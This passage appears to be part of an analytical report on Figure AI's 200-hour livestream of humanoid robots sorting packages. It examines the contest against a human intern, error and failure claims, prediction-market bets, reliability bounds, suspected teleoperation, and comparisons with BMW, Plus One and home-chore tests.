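| 4 h 30 min, lunch begins | 6,110 | 5,729 | 380 |
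| 5 h 00 min, lunch ends | 6,110 | 6,366 | −256 |
| 7 h 30 min, second rest break begins | 9,634 | 9,549 | 85 |
| 7 h 40 min, second rest break ends | 9,634 | 9,761 | −127 |
| 10 h 00 min, end | 12,924 | 12,732 | 192 |

This simple model puts the robots ahead at hour five, as the reports do. But Gérard slowed down as he tired, according to ForkLog, so he was probably further ahead before lunch than the table shows and caught up more slowly afterwards.

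The length of the contest also happened to suit Gérard. An eight-hour shift in California includes the same 50 minutes of breaks, which take up a larger share of the time. At the paces in the table, the robots would have won an eight-hour contest by about 80 packages. A twelve-hour shift normally adds a second meal break and a third rest break, and the robots would have won a contest of that length by about 470. Gérard might have worked faster, though, if he had known he could stop after eight hours.

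### Movement and strain

The robots adjusted their movements to each package, much as a person would. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours* describes them picking up light, plastic-wrapped items with one hand, balancing larger boxes with both, and stretching their upper bodies forward to reach distant packages.

The person and the robots probably differed most clearly in how they responded to mistakes. Someone who misses a package will usually reach a little further the next time, whereas Pain saw a robot miss the same package five or six times before a reset. The robots' average of 2.83 seconds includes these episodes, so they must have been somewhat faster when nothing went wrong. Fixing the repeated misses might therefore be an easier way to raise their output than making the arms move faster.

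Gérard finished with blisters on his fingers and pain in his left forearm and lower back, and said he would have quit if the contest had lasted another 30 minutes, according to Digital Today. If the packages weighed half a kilogram on average, he had moved about six and a half tonnes. The robots took packages from a chute on their left. If Gérard's station had the same layout, his left arm did much of the pulling, which could explain why that forearm hurt.

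When Adcock posted the scores, he joked that Gérard had said his left forearm was "basically broken" and added a laughing emoji. BeInCrypto and ProPakistani both took this to mean that the arm only felt broken, but Live in the Future's *Figure AI's Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* reported a real fracture and put it in the headline. The same article reported that the robots worked for another 190 hours after the contest, which is impossible because the contest took place around the middle of a 200-hour run.

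### One intern as a measure of human speed

Gérard beat the robots, but he was clearly faster than Adcock's standard for people, which was three seconds per package. At that speed and with the same 50 minutes of breaks, a person would have sorted 11,000 packages, and the robots would have won easily. Even if the three seconds already allowed for breaks, the total would have been 12,000, still fewer than the robots sorted.

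It is hard to know which of the two is closer to a normal warehouse worker. Gérard was an intern at a robotics company and presumably not a professional sorter, so someone with years of practice might have been faster, or as fast with less effort. But he was also competing on camera for a single day, and his pace left him in pain. People who sort packages five days a week have to choose a pace they can repeat the next morning. Without a larger trial, my guess could be wrong in either direction, and a 1.5% change in either side's pace would have reversed the result.

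The published scores also measure only throughput, not error rates, interventions or the effect of different kinds of parcel, as Humanoid Guide points out. If Gérard had placed 99% of his barcodes correctly and the robots 90%, he would have won by more than 1,300 correctly placed packages instead of 192. If the robots were more accurate, they could have won on that measure. Gérard might also have slowed down to check labels if only correct placements had counted.

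Adcock said of the result, "This is the last time a human will ever win." That prediction is plausible for this one task. The robots would need to be about 1.5% faster to tie Gérard in another ten-hour contest, and nearly 11% faster to match his working pace. Figure had cut its average time per package by about 30% in the previous eleven months. But a second contest at the same belt would be weak evidence of how the robots compare with people at other warehouse jobs.

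BeInCrypto suggests that Gérard's lead might not have lasted a full working week, because the robots can carry on from one shift to the next. This is certainly true if Gérard works alone, but a warehouse that runs day and night would bring in a fresh person for each shift, just as Figure brought in a charged robot.

### The last four days

The robots kept sorting after the contest and reached 200 hours on 21 May, having sorted a total of 249,560 packages. The Asia Business Daily dates the run from 14 to 22 May, almost certainly in Korean time. A stream that began at around 10 a.m. on 13 May in California would have reached 200 hours at around 6 p.m. on 21 May, which was already the morning of 22 May in Seoul.

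Over the whole run, the robots averaged 1,248 packages an hour, or 2.89 seconds each. They were about 2% faster during the contest, possibly by chance, because staff kept the chute better supplied that day, or because longer interruptions on other days pulled the average down. At their average pace, the robots would have lost to Gérard by about 450 packages.

The robots may also have slowed slightly over the week. At the pace implied by the count at 26 hours, they would have finished with about 254,900 packages, roughly 5,300 more than they did. That difference equals about four hours of work. However, the time of the early count was only approximate, and if the count was taken half an hour later than reported, nearly all of the difference disappears.

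### Why the run stopped

Figure had said it would keep going until something broke. At about 72 hours, OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* reported that the livestream would continue until a robot physically broke down. After 110 hours, The Rundown Robotics still gave "robot failure" as the end point. But Adcock said the run ended without a failure, and Human Progress' *Humanoid Robots Process 250k Packages Without Failure* quotes a report that there was no hardware failure.

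The ending looks planned. The Asia Business Daily reports that Figure's staff counted down as the robots approached 200 hours, then opened champagne. The robot at the belt stopped working, raised both arms and walked away. Sorting packages doesn't require that gesture, so somebody had presumably prepared it. heise online also describes 200 hours as the last of several extensions, after the original eight hours and then 20.

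Figure probably settled on 200 hours between 18 and 21 May, but it does not seem to have explained why. One practical reason would be that waiting for a failure can take a very long time. If the team failed once every 1,000 hours on average, the expected wait would have been about six weeks. Stopping at a round number also let the company end with a clean record, which would have been impossible under its original plan to run until a failure.

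Ending the run at 200 hours made it less informative about reliability. Running until something fails gives engineers a failure to study and the time it took to occur, while stopping earlier shows only that the first failure would have come later. Even if the record was clean, a team of robots that failed once every 67 hours on average would have about a 5% chance of getting through 200 hours without a failure (e^(−200/67)).

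In October 2026 Adcock announced that a single Figure 03 had walked on a treadmill for nine straight days, covering 560 kilometres in 1.2 million steps, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). He described it as a side project meant to push the machine until it broke and expose faults that short demonstrations miss. The test put far more continuous wear on one robot's legs than the package run had, since no robot in that run worked for more than a few hours at a time. But the walking robot was powered by a cable and handled no packages, so the test did not cover charging, handoffs or grasping.

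## Were there no failures and no human help?

Adcock said the robots worked for 200 hours without a failure. Others have restated this to mean that no robot broke down, that the work never stopped, that the robots made no mistakes, or that nobody helped them. Each of these can be true while the others are false. For example, if a robot breaks down and another takes its place, the work continues. If somebody keeps clearing jams, the work may never stop even though the robots could not have managed alone.

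| Claim | Who made it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| No hardware broke down | Interesting Engineering, as quoted by Human Progress, and heise online | A robot that left because of a fault |
| The team never stopped | Adcock and Figure | A period when no robot could do the task |
| The robots made no package errors | Apparently nobody at Figure | One package dropped or laid the wrong way |
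| Nobody intervened | Adcock, about remote control; some headlines, about all human help | Any remote or on-site action that helped the robots continue |

Headlines exaggerated the claim about human help the most. Adcock denied that anyone was operating the robots remotely. The Machine Herald reported more than 80 hours "Without a Single Human Intervention" in its headline, which would also rule out help from someone standing beside the belt.

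### What Figure's definition leaves out

Figure judges a shift by whether the whole team stopped. This is reasonable, since people drop packages too and a warehouse manager cares most about whether somebody is still working at the belt. But the definition excludes nearly everything viewers saw go wrong.

Figure's definition of failure also has no time limit. If a robot got stuck, reset itself and was sorting again after 90 seconds, Figure would presumably not count this as a failure, but a customer whose machinery backs up after 30 seconds might. It is also unclear when a series of errors becomes a failure. If a robot placed 500 packages in a row with their labels facing the wrong way, the belt would stay full and the counter would keep rising. Each package would be a single error, even though a parcel centre would not consider the robot to be doing its job.

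After 30 hours, Figure made a stronger claim, reporting "no downtime", according to TechRepublic. This cannot be literally true, because packages stop moving for at least a few seconds during a reset or a handoff. Figure probably meant there had been no long interruption.

### Errors with individual packages

The robots made errors. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, found the run impressive because it seemed to go on for so long without a failure. But Howard also saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the conveyor, according to Humanoid Guide's summary of a Business Insider report. heise online mentions both kinds of error. TechRadar's reporter, who watched part of the first eight hours, saw the robots sort packages correctly, with a couple of exceptions.

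The AI News video shows how some packages ended up off the belt. In one scene, the robot sweeps a box off the side when it is about to move a white package. In another, it reaches for a black package and sweeps off a red one. Unlike the missed grasps that led to resets, these mistakes happened because the robot's hand or arm hit a package it wasn't trying to pick up. A policy can choose a good target and a good grip and still make this mistake if it doesn't leave enough room for the rest of the arm.

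The only estimate of how often packages fell comes from Pain, a blogger, who wrote that the robot had a habit of flinging "one in every hundred packages" off the side. At that rate, about 2,500 of the full run's 249,560 packages would have fallen, or 12 an hour. The estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, since Pain doesn't describe counting anything, and people often use "one in a hundred" to mean "now and then".

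Karim Virani, a member of a hobby robotics club, saw one error, with a bagged item, in five minutes of watching, according to Messerschmidt's forwarded mailing-list thread. At the run's usual pace, about 105 packages would have passed in that time. One error in 105 packages is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%. Messerschmidt saw several boxes laid the wrong way on the same day. Both accounts could easily be right, because the robots handled bags better than boxes and Messerschmidt may have watched while more boxes were coming round.

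Figure's own 2025 results suggest that the total could have been higher than Pain's estimate. At the 94.4% barcode accuracy that Figure reported in June 2025, the robots would have placed about 14,000 of the 249,560 packages wrongly. A viewer would then have seen about six errors in five minutes, whereas Virani saw one. That points to a lower rate, at least for errors that are easy to notice on video, but five minutes out of 200 hours is a very small sample.

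Figure has not published detailed uptime statistics or error rates, as AI Productivity's *Figure AI Ran Its Robots Nonstop for 8 Days* notes. The error rate could be 1% or 5%, and the difference matters greatly to a customer.

### Whether any robot broke down

No report describes a robot falling over or collapsing at the belt. This is fairly good evidence that none did, because so many people were watching that news of a fall would have spread online quickly. The stream had passed 3 million views by the 24-hour mark, according to Humanoid Guide, and Pain wrote that people in the chat treated even an ordinary mistake as an event.

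Viewers could have missed smaller faults, because a robot leaving for maintenance would look much the same as one leaving to charge. Figure would not count a maintenance exit as a failure, so the run could have included several breakdowns and still have had "zero failures".

At least two robots left the run without explanation. Alan Timm wrote in the mailing-list thread he had started that he could find no reason why Frank left on the second day, and Gary later disappeared from the list of working robots too. Figure may have wanted to give other robots a turn, but a worn finger or an overheating motor would explain the changes equally well, so the claim that no hardware broke down is unproven.

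### The bet on a two-minute pause

The best outside evidence on whether the team stopped comes from people who bet on it through Polymarket, an online prediction market where users trade shares in the possible outcomes of an event. A share pays one dollar if its outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 70%. One set of bets was on how long Figure's robots would run without failure, with separate shares for outcomes such as "50 to 100 hours" and "at least 200 hours".

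For these bets, Polymarket counted a failure if the package counter did not rise for two minutes, and dated the failure to the start of that pause. The robots normally handled about 42 packages in two minutes, so an ordinary reset or handoff would not qualify. If Figure officially ended the demonstration early, the hours up to that point would count. A video interruption would count as a failure only if Figure said a failure had occurred.

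This rule is broader than Figure's because it ignores who or what caused a pause, so an empty chute or a stopped conveyor would count against the robots. It is also narrower, because it ignores any help they received as long as the counter kept rising. Its great advantage is that some traders would make money by spotting a two-minute pause, and others would lose money if somebody invented one.

Related bets suggest that traders followed the package counter closely. The final prices on Struct's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run for less than 8 hours without failure* indicate that the robots sorted at least 10,250 but fewer than 10,500 packages in the first eight hours, which fills a gap in Figure's own reporting. The robots therefore averaged between 2.74 and 2.81 seconds per package over the original shift, faster than the three seconds Adcock gave for people.

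On 17 May, a bet that the robots would run for at least 200 hours without failure had traded at about 69 cents. By 06:04 UTC on 18 May (11:04 p.m. on 17 May in California), the price was 1 cent, and almost all of the drop came in the preceding hour, according to Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run for at least 200 hours without failure?* (2026). The run was then about 109 hours old. The price of "between 100 and 200 hours" rose to 99 cents, as Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run between 100 and 200 hours without failure?* shows. The final prices on Struct are 100% for "between 100 and 200 hours" and zero for "at least 200 hours".

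Under the rule, only an official end before 200 hours or a two-minute pause could have produced this result. Figure did not end the run that night. About three hours after the price fell, ForkLog reported that the robots were still sorting, and they continued until 21 May. The settlement therefore implies that the counter stopped for at least two minutes after hour 100.

No report seems to give a cause. The contest between the robots and Gérard ended the same evening, but probably too early to explain the fall in price. Adcock announced the contest at 10:02 a.m. in California and gave the final scores at 8:14 p.m., according to the times encoded in the identification numbers of his X posts, which ForkLog reproduced. The price fell between about 10 and 11 p.m., two to three hours later. Traders could have been slow to notice a pause at the end of the contest, especially as only about $8,800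 in offers was available on that bet, but it is more likely that something happened later in the evening.

The counter may have stopped because a robot stayed stuck through several resets or a handoff went wrong. But the chute could also have run empty, the counter itself could have frozen, or somebody could have switched off the conveyor to tidy up after the contest. The settlement process would not have distinguished between these causes. Somebody proposes a result, which stands unless another person disputes it. If the evidence is ambiguous, holders of a digital token called UMA decide whether the counter stopped, without investigating why.

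Even so, the bets support Figure more than they hurt it. By hour 110 of the run, someone had already proposed a settlement for the 50-to-100-hour outcome, and the answer was no, according to Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run between 50 and 100 hours without failure?* (2026). That result implies that there was no two-minute pause in the first 100 hours, although anyone holding shares in a shorter run had a reason to find one.

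Whether the later pause contradicts "zero failures" depends on how it ended. Adcock could fairly say that the team had recovered if a robot freed itself after three minutes, but his claim would be false if a person had to restart something on the robots' side. The package count doesn't help much. The total was about four hours' work below what the team's early pace would have produced, but either pauses or a slightly slower average pace could explain that.

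Traders apparently thought another pause was possible. On 19 May, Polymarket opened a new bet with the same two-minute rule, counting only pauses from that date. With less than a day left, the price implied an 83% chance of no pause, according to Polymarket's *Will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure Through May 21* (2026). If a full day remained, that corresponds to an average of one pause every 129 hours (−24 / ln 0.83). People had traded only about $3,000 on this bet, so the price is a rough guide at best.

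### How much reliability a clean record proves

If Figure is right that the team had no failures, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on how unreliable the team could still be.

Assume that failures happen at random, at a constant average rate of one every M hours. The chance of running for T hours without a failure is then e^(−T/M). That chance is 5% when T/M is about 3, because −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0. If M were less than a third of T, the clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Engineers therefore call T/3 the 95% lower bound on the mean time between failures. The NIST/SEMATECH *e-Handbook of Statistical Methods*, a standard reference for reliability work, gives this formula for tests without failures.

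If there were failures, the same reasoning applies with a larger divisor: 4.74 for one failure and 6.30 for two.

| Run | Failures | Lower bound on mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (June 2025) | 0 | 20 minutes |
| 8 hours | 0 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 hours | 0 | 8 hours |
| 200 hours | 0 | 67 hours |
| 200 hours | 1 | 42 hours |
| 200 hours | 2 | 32 hours |

Extending the run from eight hours to 200 provided 25 times as much evidence about reliability. If the pause on 18 May was the only failure, the lower bound on the average time between failures drops from 67 hours to 42.

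These are lower bounds, so the true average could be thousands of hours, but the run was too short to show that. A team that failed every 67 hours would stop about two and a half times a week at a station that never closes. Figure would need 3,000 hours without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a team can average 1,000 hours between failures. That would take about 18 weeks at one station, or less than two weeks at ten.

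The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- **The failure rate is constant.** Real machines often fail more when they are new and again when they wear out. Two hundred hours, spread over several robots, is probably too short to reveal much wear.
- **Failures are independent.** All the robots run the same policy, so an arrangement of packages that defeats one may defeat the next.
- **Conditions stay the same.** The bound applies to this loop of packages at this station. It could be much too optimistic for a warehouse with unfamiliar parcels.
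- **The run is not a selected success.** Figure announced the stream in advance, so it could not quietly discard a bad attempt. Moving the planned end from eight hours to 200 does no harm either, because the chance of 200 clean hours is the same however often the plan changes.

The last assumption is that nobody intervened to prevent a failure. If a person cleared a jam whenever the robots were about to stop, the 67 hours would measure the combined performance of the robots and that person.

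### Was somebody steering the robots?

Viewers began to suspect teleoperation when a robot raised a hand to its head, which some took as a sign that an operator was adjusting a virtual-reality headset, TechRadar reported. The idea is plausible because in many teleoperation systems the robot's arms copy the operator's, so a person who reaches up to straighten a headset makes the robot touch its own head. The pauses before resets also made some viewers suspicious, according to The Rundown Robotics.

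Adcock flatly denied any hidden teleoperation, as The Rundown Robotics also reported. He said the gesture was the robot lifting its arm out of the way of the metal chute. The video evidence fits this well. AI News shows the same movement at two points in the first shift, and Pain saw it a week later whenever the robot turned toward the chute. An operator with a loose headset would adjust it at irregular moments, not at the same point in the work cycle.

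This removes the reason for suspicion but does not prove that the robots were autonomous. A person steering the robot would also have to keep its arm clear of the wall. Since the policy learned from operators, the robot might make human-looking gestures whether or not anyone was controlling it.

The robots' mistakes are better evidence against remote control. The robot that Pain watched kept missing the same package, and a person looking through its cameras would almost certainly have reached further by the second or third attempt. It would also be odd for an operator to waver between packages without choosing one.

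The pace makes constant teleoperation even less likely. Over 200 hours, the robots averaged only about a tenth of a second longer per package than Gérard did over ten hours by hand. Operators using headsets would have had to work at nearly his speed, in shifts, day and night for more than a week. People are usually slower when they control a robot remotely.

None of this rules out brief remote help. Somebody could have watched the cameras and taken over for a few seconds when a robot got stuck. Thirty seconds of remote control per hour would add up to only 100 minutes over the whole run and would barely change the average pace. The repeated misses suggest that nobody was doing this consistently, since help would have been most useful then.

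The evidence for the rest is mostly Adcock's word. Glitchwire repeats the company's position as "no teleoperation, no cloud connection, no human in the loop" but describes no independent check. The Rundown Robotics called the sorting "largely autonomous" but didn't explain the exceptions.

Figure sells robots and raises billions from investors, so it had an obvious reason to make its robots look independent, although TechRadar's reporter thought it had no reason to lie. But lying would have been very risky. Any teleoperators working around the clock would have known the truth, as would many of their colleagues, and one of them could have told a journalist. Adcock's denial of teleoperation is therefore probably true, and almost certainly true of most of the run.

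### Possible help beside the belt

Pain thought he saw somebody nudging packages down the chute with a pole. If he was right, this was human intervention, but it would not contradict anything Adcock said about teleoperation, because the robot would still have chosen all its own movements.

Pain's sighting is weak evidence. He was unsure of it, and no other account of the run seems to mention such a person. The object could have been part of the machinery. But Pain loved the stream, so he had no obvious reason to look for tricks.

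How much a nudge would matter depends on why the robot had stopped. If packages had jammed further up the chute, out of the robot's reach, the fault would lie with the chute, and a human sorter might have needed the same help. If the packages were within reach and the policy failed to select one, the problem would be more serious. The robot's wavering sometimes ended when a package happened to move, so a person with a pole could cut a pause short by moving one. One nudge an hour would mean about 200 interventions over the run, and the counter would not record them.

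Someone probably also had to pick up the packages that fell. If the belt was a loop, as an investor said, fallen packages would have stayed off it until someone put them back. At Pain's rate, about 12 packages fell every hour. Without help, a loop of 300 packages would have been empty after about a day, and one of 1,000 after a little more than three days. Even if only one package in 1,000 fell, the loop would have lost 250 during the run.

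The size of the loop is unknown, and Figure could have built something under the belt to return fallen packages. If it didn't, staff must have put packages back or added new ones. They were close enough to do so, since Timm wrote that Adcock "slapped name tags" on the robots during the run.

Restocking the loop is an intervention in the strict sense, because the robots could not have continued without packages. A claim that nobody intervened in any way for 200 hours is therefore probably false. Still, most people would consider restocking much less important than freeing a stuck robot, and a warehouse could probably tolerate it. If each fallen package took 20 seconds to retrieve, 12 an hour would take a worker four minutes, so one person could look after about 15 stations.

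### Records that would settle the matter

Figure could resolve most of these questions with records that it probably has or could easily have made:

- **The complete video with the counter visible.** Anyone could then list every pause longer than, say, ten seconds and find the one that decided the bet on 18 May. It would also allow an outsider to count errors in randomly chosen hours.
- **A barcode scanner's log.** A scanner under the belt would register every readable label. Comparing its total with the package counter would give the share of packages that the robots placed correctly.
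- **Control logs from each robot.** These should identify whether the policy or a person issued each command. A record of all wireless traffic to the robots would be a useful check, since it would be harder to fake consistently.
- **A history for each machine.** With serial numbers, hours at the belt, resets, faults and repairs, it would be clear why Frank and Gary left.
- **Video of the chute, the floor and the charging stands.** A second camera with a wide view would have shown whether anybody used a pole, picked up packages or helped a robot onto its charger.
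- **A staff log and a package inventory.** Figure could list everyone who entered the area and why, and how many packages it added to the loop or retrieved from the floor.

All these records would come from Figure, so an independent observer would make them much more convincing. The observer could stand beside the belt, choose some of the packages and write down every time somebody touched a robot or a parcel.

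## How the run compares with other long shifts and with warehouse work

Before the livestream, Figure had run humanoids in a customer's factory for far more than 200 hours. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of Figure 02 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. It took the parts from racks or bins and set them on a fixture, a frame that holds them in place while robot arms weld them.

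### Five hours a day at BMW

Eleven months contain about 240 weekdays. Ten hours per weekday would total about 2,400 hours, nearly twice what Figure reports. The reported total averages just over five hours per weekday.

The likely reason is that the robot did not work full shifts from the start. Figure delivered robots to the plant within six months of getting Figure 02 running and launched the full deployment within ten months, so testing probably took about four of the 11 months. Figure also refers to "six months of daily runtime". Six months contain about 130 weekdays, so 1,250 hours would average 9.6 hours a day, close to a ten-hour shift. This assumes that testing added few hours to the total.

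The timeline is also relevant to an older dispute. Del Rey quotes a February 2025 post in which Adcock wrote that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". Figure began retiring Figure 02 after it released Figure 03 in October 2025. If the 11 months ended at about that time, testing would have lasted until the spring, so the robots were probably not yet in daily production in February.

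The robot also seems to have spent much of its running time waiting. Each cycle used three parts, so 90,000 parts means 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars. Over 1,250 hours, that averages 150 seconds per cycle, but the job required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. At 84 seconds per cycle, the robot would have finished in 700 hours. The other 550 must have gone into waiting for the line, stoppages or slower cycles, perhaps during testing. In the package run, the chute kept the robots busy nearly all the time.

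Figure published targets for accuracy and human help at BMW but no results. It wanted the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, with no interventions, which it defined as a person having to pause or reset the robot. heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* also presents both numbers as goals. A robot that just met the accuracy target could still have failed in 300 cycles. There were evidently some interventions, because Figure writes that "every intervention logged" shaped its later work.

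Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" and names the forearm as the part that failed most. The forearm has three joints in a tight space, which makes it hard to cool. In Figure 02 it also held a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed that board from Figure 03 and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the computer.

Package sorting is hard on wrists, so the 2026 run was a relevant test of the new design, but it was a short test for any single robot. If the five names that appeared during the run belonged to five machines, each worked at the belt for about 40 hours on average. BMW's plant therefore probably provided more evidence about wear, although Figure has not disclosed how many robots shared the 1,250 hours. But staff at BMW could repair robots at night and on weekends. The package run had no such breaks, although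 Figure could swap robots.

Figure 03 has since gone to BMW's Spartanburg plant for a different job, called sequencing. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to put them into a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the work as a "first demonstration" and says the robot also pulls a heavy metal cart. Neither company gives hours, part counts or accuracy. Sacra, which researches private companies, says the plant has 40 Figure 03s, but that is hard to reconcile with BMW's account of a robot just starting on one use case.

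### Plus One's eight hours and the case for fixed arms

In May 2026, the warehouse automation company Plus One Robotics streamed its own eight-hour shift. Its robotic system completed 19,784 picks at an average of 1.45 seconds per parcel, according to Robotics and Automation News. That was nearly twice the 10,250 to 10,500 packages that Figure's robots sorted in their first eight hours. The system was also much faster than Figure's intern, who would have sorted about 11,300 in eight hours at his working pace without breaks.

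Both companies' robots fed parcels into a sorting line, but Figure's also had to turn each barcode face down. It is unclear whether Plus One's system had to do this, how many arms it used or whether anybody helped it. If two arms shared the work, each took 2.9 seconds per parcel, about the same as a Figure 03.

A customer may not care about these differences. The designer of a permanent station can install a scanner with cameras on several sides, which reads most labels whichever way they face, so nobody has to turn the packages. The designer can also bolt the arms to the floor and run them on mains power, as the hobbyist Marco Walther proposed for Figure's belt. At the average pace of the 200-hour run, Figure would need two positions to match Plus One's rate, and at least three humanoids to keep both positions filled while robots charge.

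The usual argument for a humanoid is that it can leave the station and do something else. Figure argues this most directly in its account of sequencing at BMW, which it calls "structurally infeasible" for fixed automation or a six-axis arm, the standard factory robot. The robot has to place thin parts with both hands, step sideways as it works, and then pull the cart. An arm bolted to the floor can't do all of this, but a two-armed robot on a wheeled base might, so the argument supports mobility more strongly than it supports legs.

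BMW plans to use several kinds of machine together. The humanoid fills the trolley, a tugger train or self-driving transport robot takes it to the line, and six-axis arms weld in the body shop. The company calls humanoids a complement to its existing automation and sees their potential mainly in monotonous, physically demanding or risky work.

I think the choice between humanoids and a fixed arm depends mostly on how many hours a day the station is busy. If parcels arrive only during a four-hour evening peak, a fixed arm would stand idle for 20 hours a day, whereas humanoids could spend some of that time unloading trucks, if they were capable of it. At a station that is busy around the clock, like the one in Figure's livestream, a humanoid has no time for other work, so the faster fixed arm has a clear advantage.

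### Was it the first or the longest?

Adcock called the run "uncharted territory" when it passed eight hours. The best support for this is The Machine Herald's 18 May report that Tesla, Boston Dynamics and 1X had not publicly logged a comparable continuous shift. The report doesn't cover unpublicized shifts or Chinese makers such as Unitree and UBTech, so it cannot establish that Figure's run was the first or the longest in the world.

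Agility Robotics disputed that Figure was first. Its humanoid, Digit, had been working in customers' facilities since 2023. When asked about the livestream at an event in San Francisco, Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago," according to Humanoid Guide. He was referring to deployments with Amazon, the parts maker Schaeffler and the logistics company GXO.

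Hurst was right if "that" means putting humanoids into customers' warehouses, which Agility had done before May 2026. A customer's site is also a harder place to work than a company's own premises. But the reports of his remark describe no continuous run with a stated number of hours, a public counter or a record of human help. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found only one deployment that a customer had confirmed, and Agility's stock market filing shows three robots at its flagship customer. There is therefore no published Digit shift to compare with Figure's 200 hours.

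Figure's treadmill test in October 2026 lasted about 216 hours, longer than the package run, and the robot took about as many steps as Figure estimates for the whole BMW deployment. The package run is still the longest Figure has shown of robots handling objects without a scheduled break.

| Run | Length | Amount of work | Average per hour | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, 2025 | over 1,250 hours, in shifts | over 90,000 parts | about 72 | Some interventions, number unpublished |
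| Figure 03 sorting packages, May 2026 | 200 hours | 249,560 packages | 1,248 | No teleoperation, according to Adcock; help on site unclear |
| Plus One's parcel system, May 2026 | 8 hours | 19,784 picks | about 2,470 | Not stated |
| Figure 03 on a treadmill, October 2026 | about 216 hours | 1.2 million steps | about 5,600 | Not stated; powered by a cable |
| Digit at customers' sites, since 2023 | No total in the reports cited here | No total in the reports cited here | Unknown | Unknown |

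A 200-hour run is unremarkable among warehouse robots in general. Amazon's Robin arms together handle three million packages a day, so they would match Figure's total for the run in about two hours.

### How much of warehouse work this was

The best-known criticism of the livestream is that it looked like a "science project". Some reports credit the phrase to an Agility executive, but Humanoid Guide's summary of the Business Insider article attributes it to Ayanna Howard, the Ohio State roboticist. The Machine Herald, which took the phrase from Crypto Briefing, also attributes it to her. The confusion probably arose because the Business Insider article also quotes Agility's Hurst.

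Howard's main point was that the robots did one small part of package sorting. A logistics centre must also handle exceptions, such as a torn label, a leaking parcel or a box too big for the belt. People usually deal with these exceptions, which can take a lot of time even when they are rare. According to AI Brief's *Figure AI turns a package-sorting robot into a 24-hour livestream test* (2026), Howard thought the robots were still far from being fully autonomous logistics workers.

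The looping belt narrowed the job further and made damage less important. The Machine Herald cites BigGo Finance for a breakage rate of 0.3%, which no other outlet seems to have confirmed. If the rate is correct and applies to every package handled, the robots damaged about 750 packages during the run, or 90 a day. That would have been only a nuisance on Figure's loop, but it would matter more in a real parcel centre, where the packages belong to customers.

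Adcock promised only "a full 8-hr shift at human performance levels" in his launch post, and Figure never presented the livestream as a test of a whole warehouse. Many people in parcel centres also spend a whole shift at one station, and Amazon's robotic arms do little besides sort packages, so a robot that could only do this job could still be useful.

The criticism applies more strongly to the idea that the run demonstrated a general-purpose worker. To give customers a reason to choose a humanoid over a fixed arm, Figure has to show that its robots can learn several jobs and do them in unfamiliar places. TechRepublic adds that buyers will want the same performance in real warehouses or factories, with data on safety, uptime and cost.

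### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, four months after the run, Figure tested its robots in new places, though in homes instead of warehouses. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Figure 03 robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. The robots used Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix-02.

Helix 2.5 first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people at work. Figure then trained a separate version for each chore on data from locations other than the test homes. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* stresses that the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but the chores were not. For comparison, Figure also trained policies with the same network design and chore data, but without Index.

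A Korean account of the test, 박정환 (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives the number of successes for each chore:

| Chore | What the robot had to complete | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them all in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
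| Making a bed | Place two pillows and both duvet corners at the top and spread the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the result without Index as 9%, but 35 successes in 420 trials is 8.3%. Using 9% makes the improvement about 6.2 times instead of 6.8.

Figure defined failure much more strictly in the homes than at the conveyor, so the "zero failures" at the conveyor don't show that the robots were far more competent there. In the homes, a single forgotten toy or safety intervention made the whole trial a failure. At the conveyor, a robot could misplace any number of packages without it counting as a failure.

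In the toy test, a 40% success rate for the whole room would mean about 94% per toy if each of the 14 toys had the same independent chance of ending up in the basket (0.4^(1/14)). Figure's 2025 sorting policy placed 94.4% of barcodes correctly, so under the same assumption it would have handled 14 packages in a row without a mistake about 45% of the time (0.944^14), close to the toy test's 40%.

The 200-hour run showed that the robots could repeat one job for a long time in a place Figure had prepared. The home test measured how often they could finish a job in an unfamiliar place, but each trial was short. Speed also mattered much less, because the robots had up to a minute per toy, about twenty times as long as they took per package. A policy could easily do well at one test and badly at the other. For example, it might work perfectly on one conveyor but fail on the next, or work in any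 home but fail after an hour.

With half as much chore data, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in unfamiliar homes as Helix-02 had at a single site where Figure had collected data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If that rate was for the same chores, Helix-02 failed in roughly four out of ten trials even in a familiar place. Yet Helix-02 sorted packages for 200 hours.

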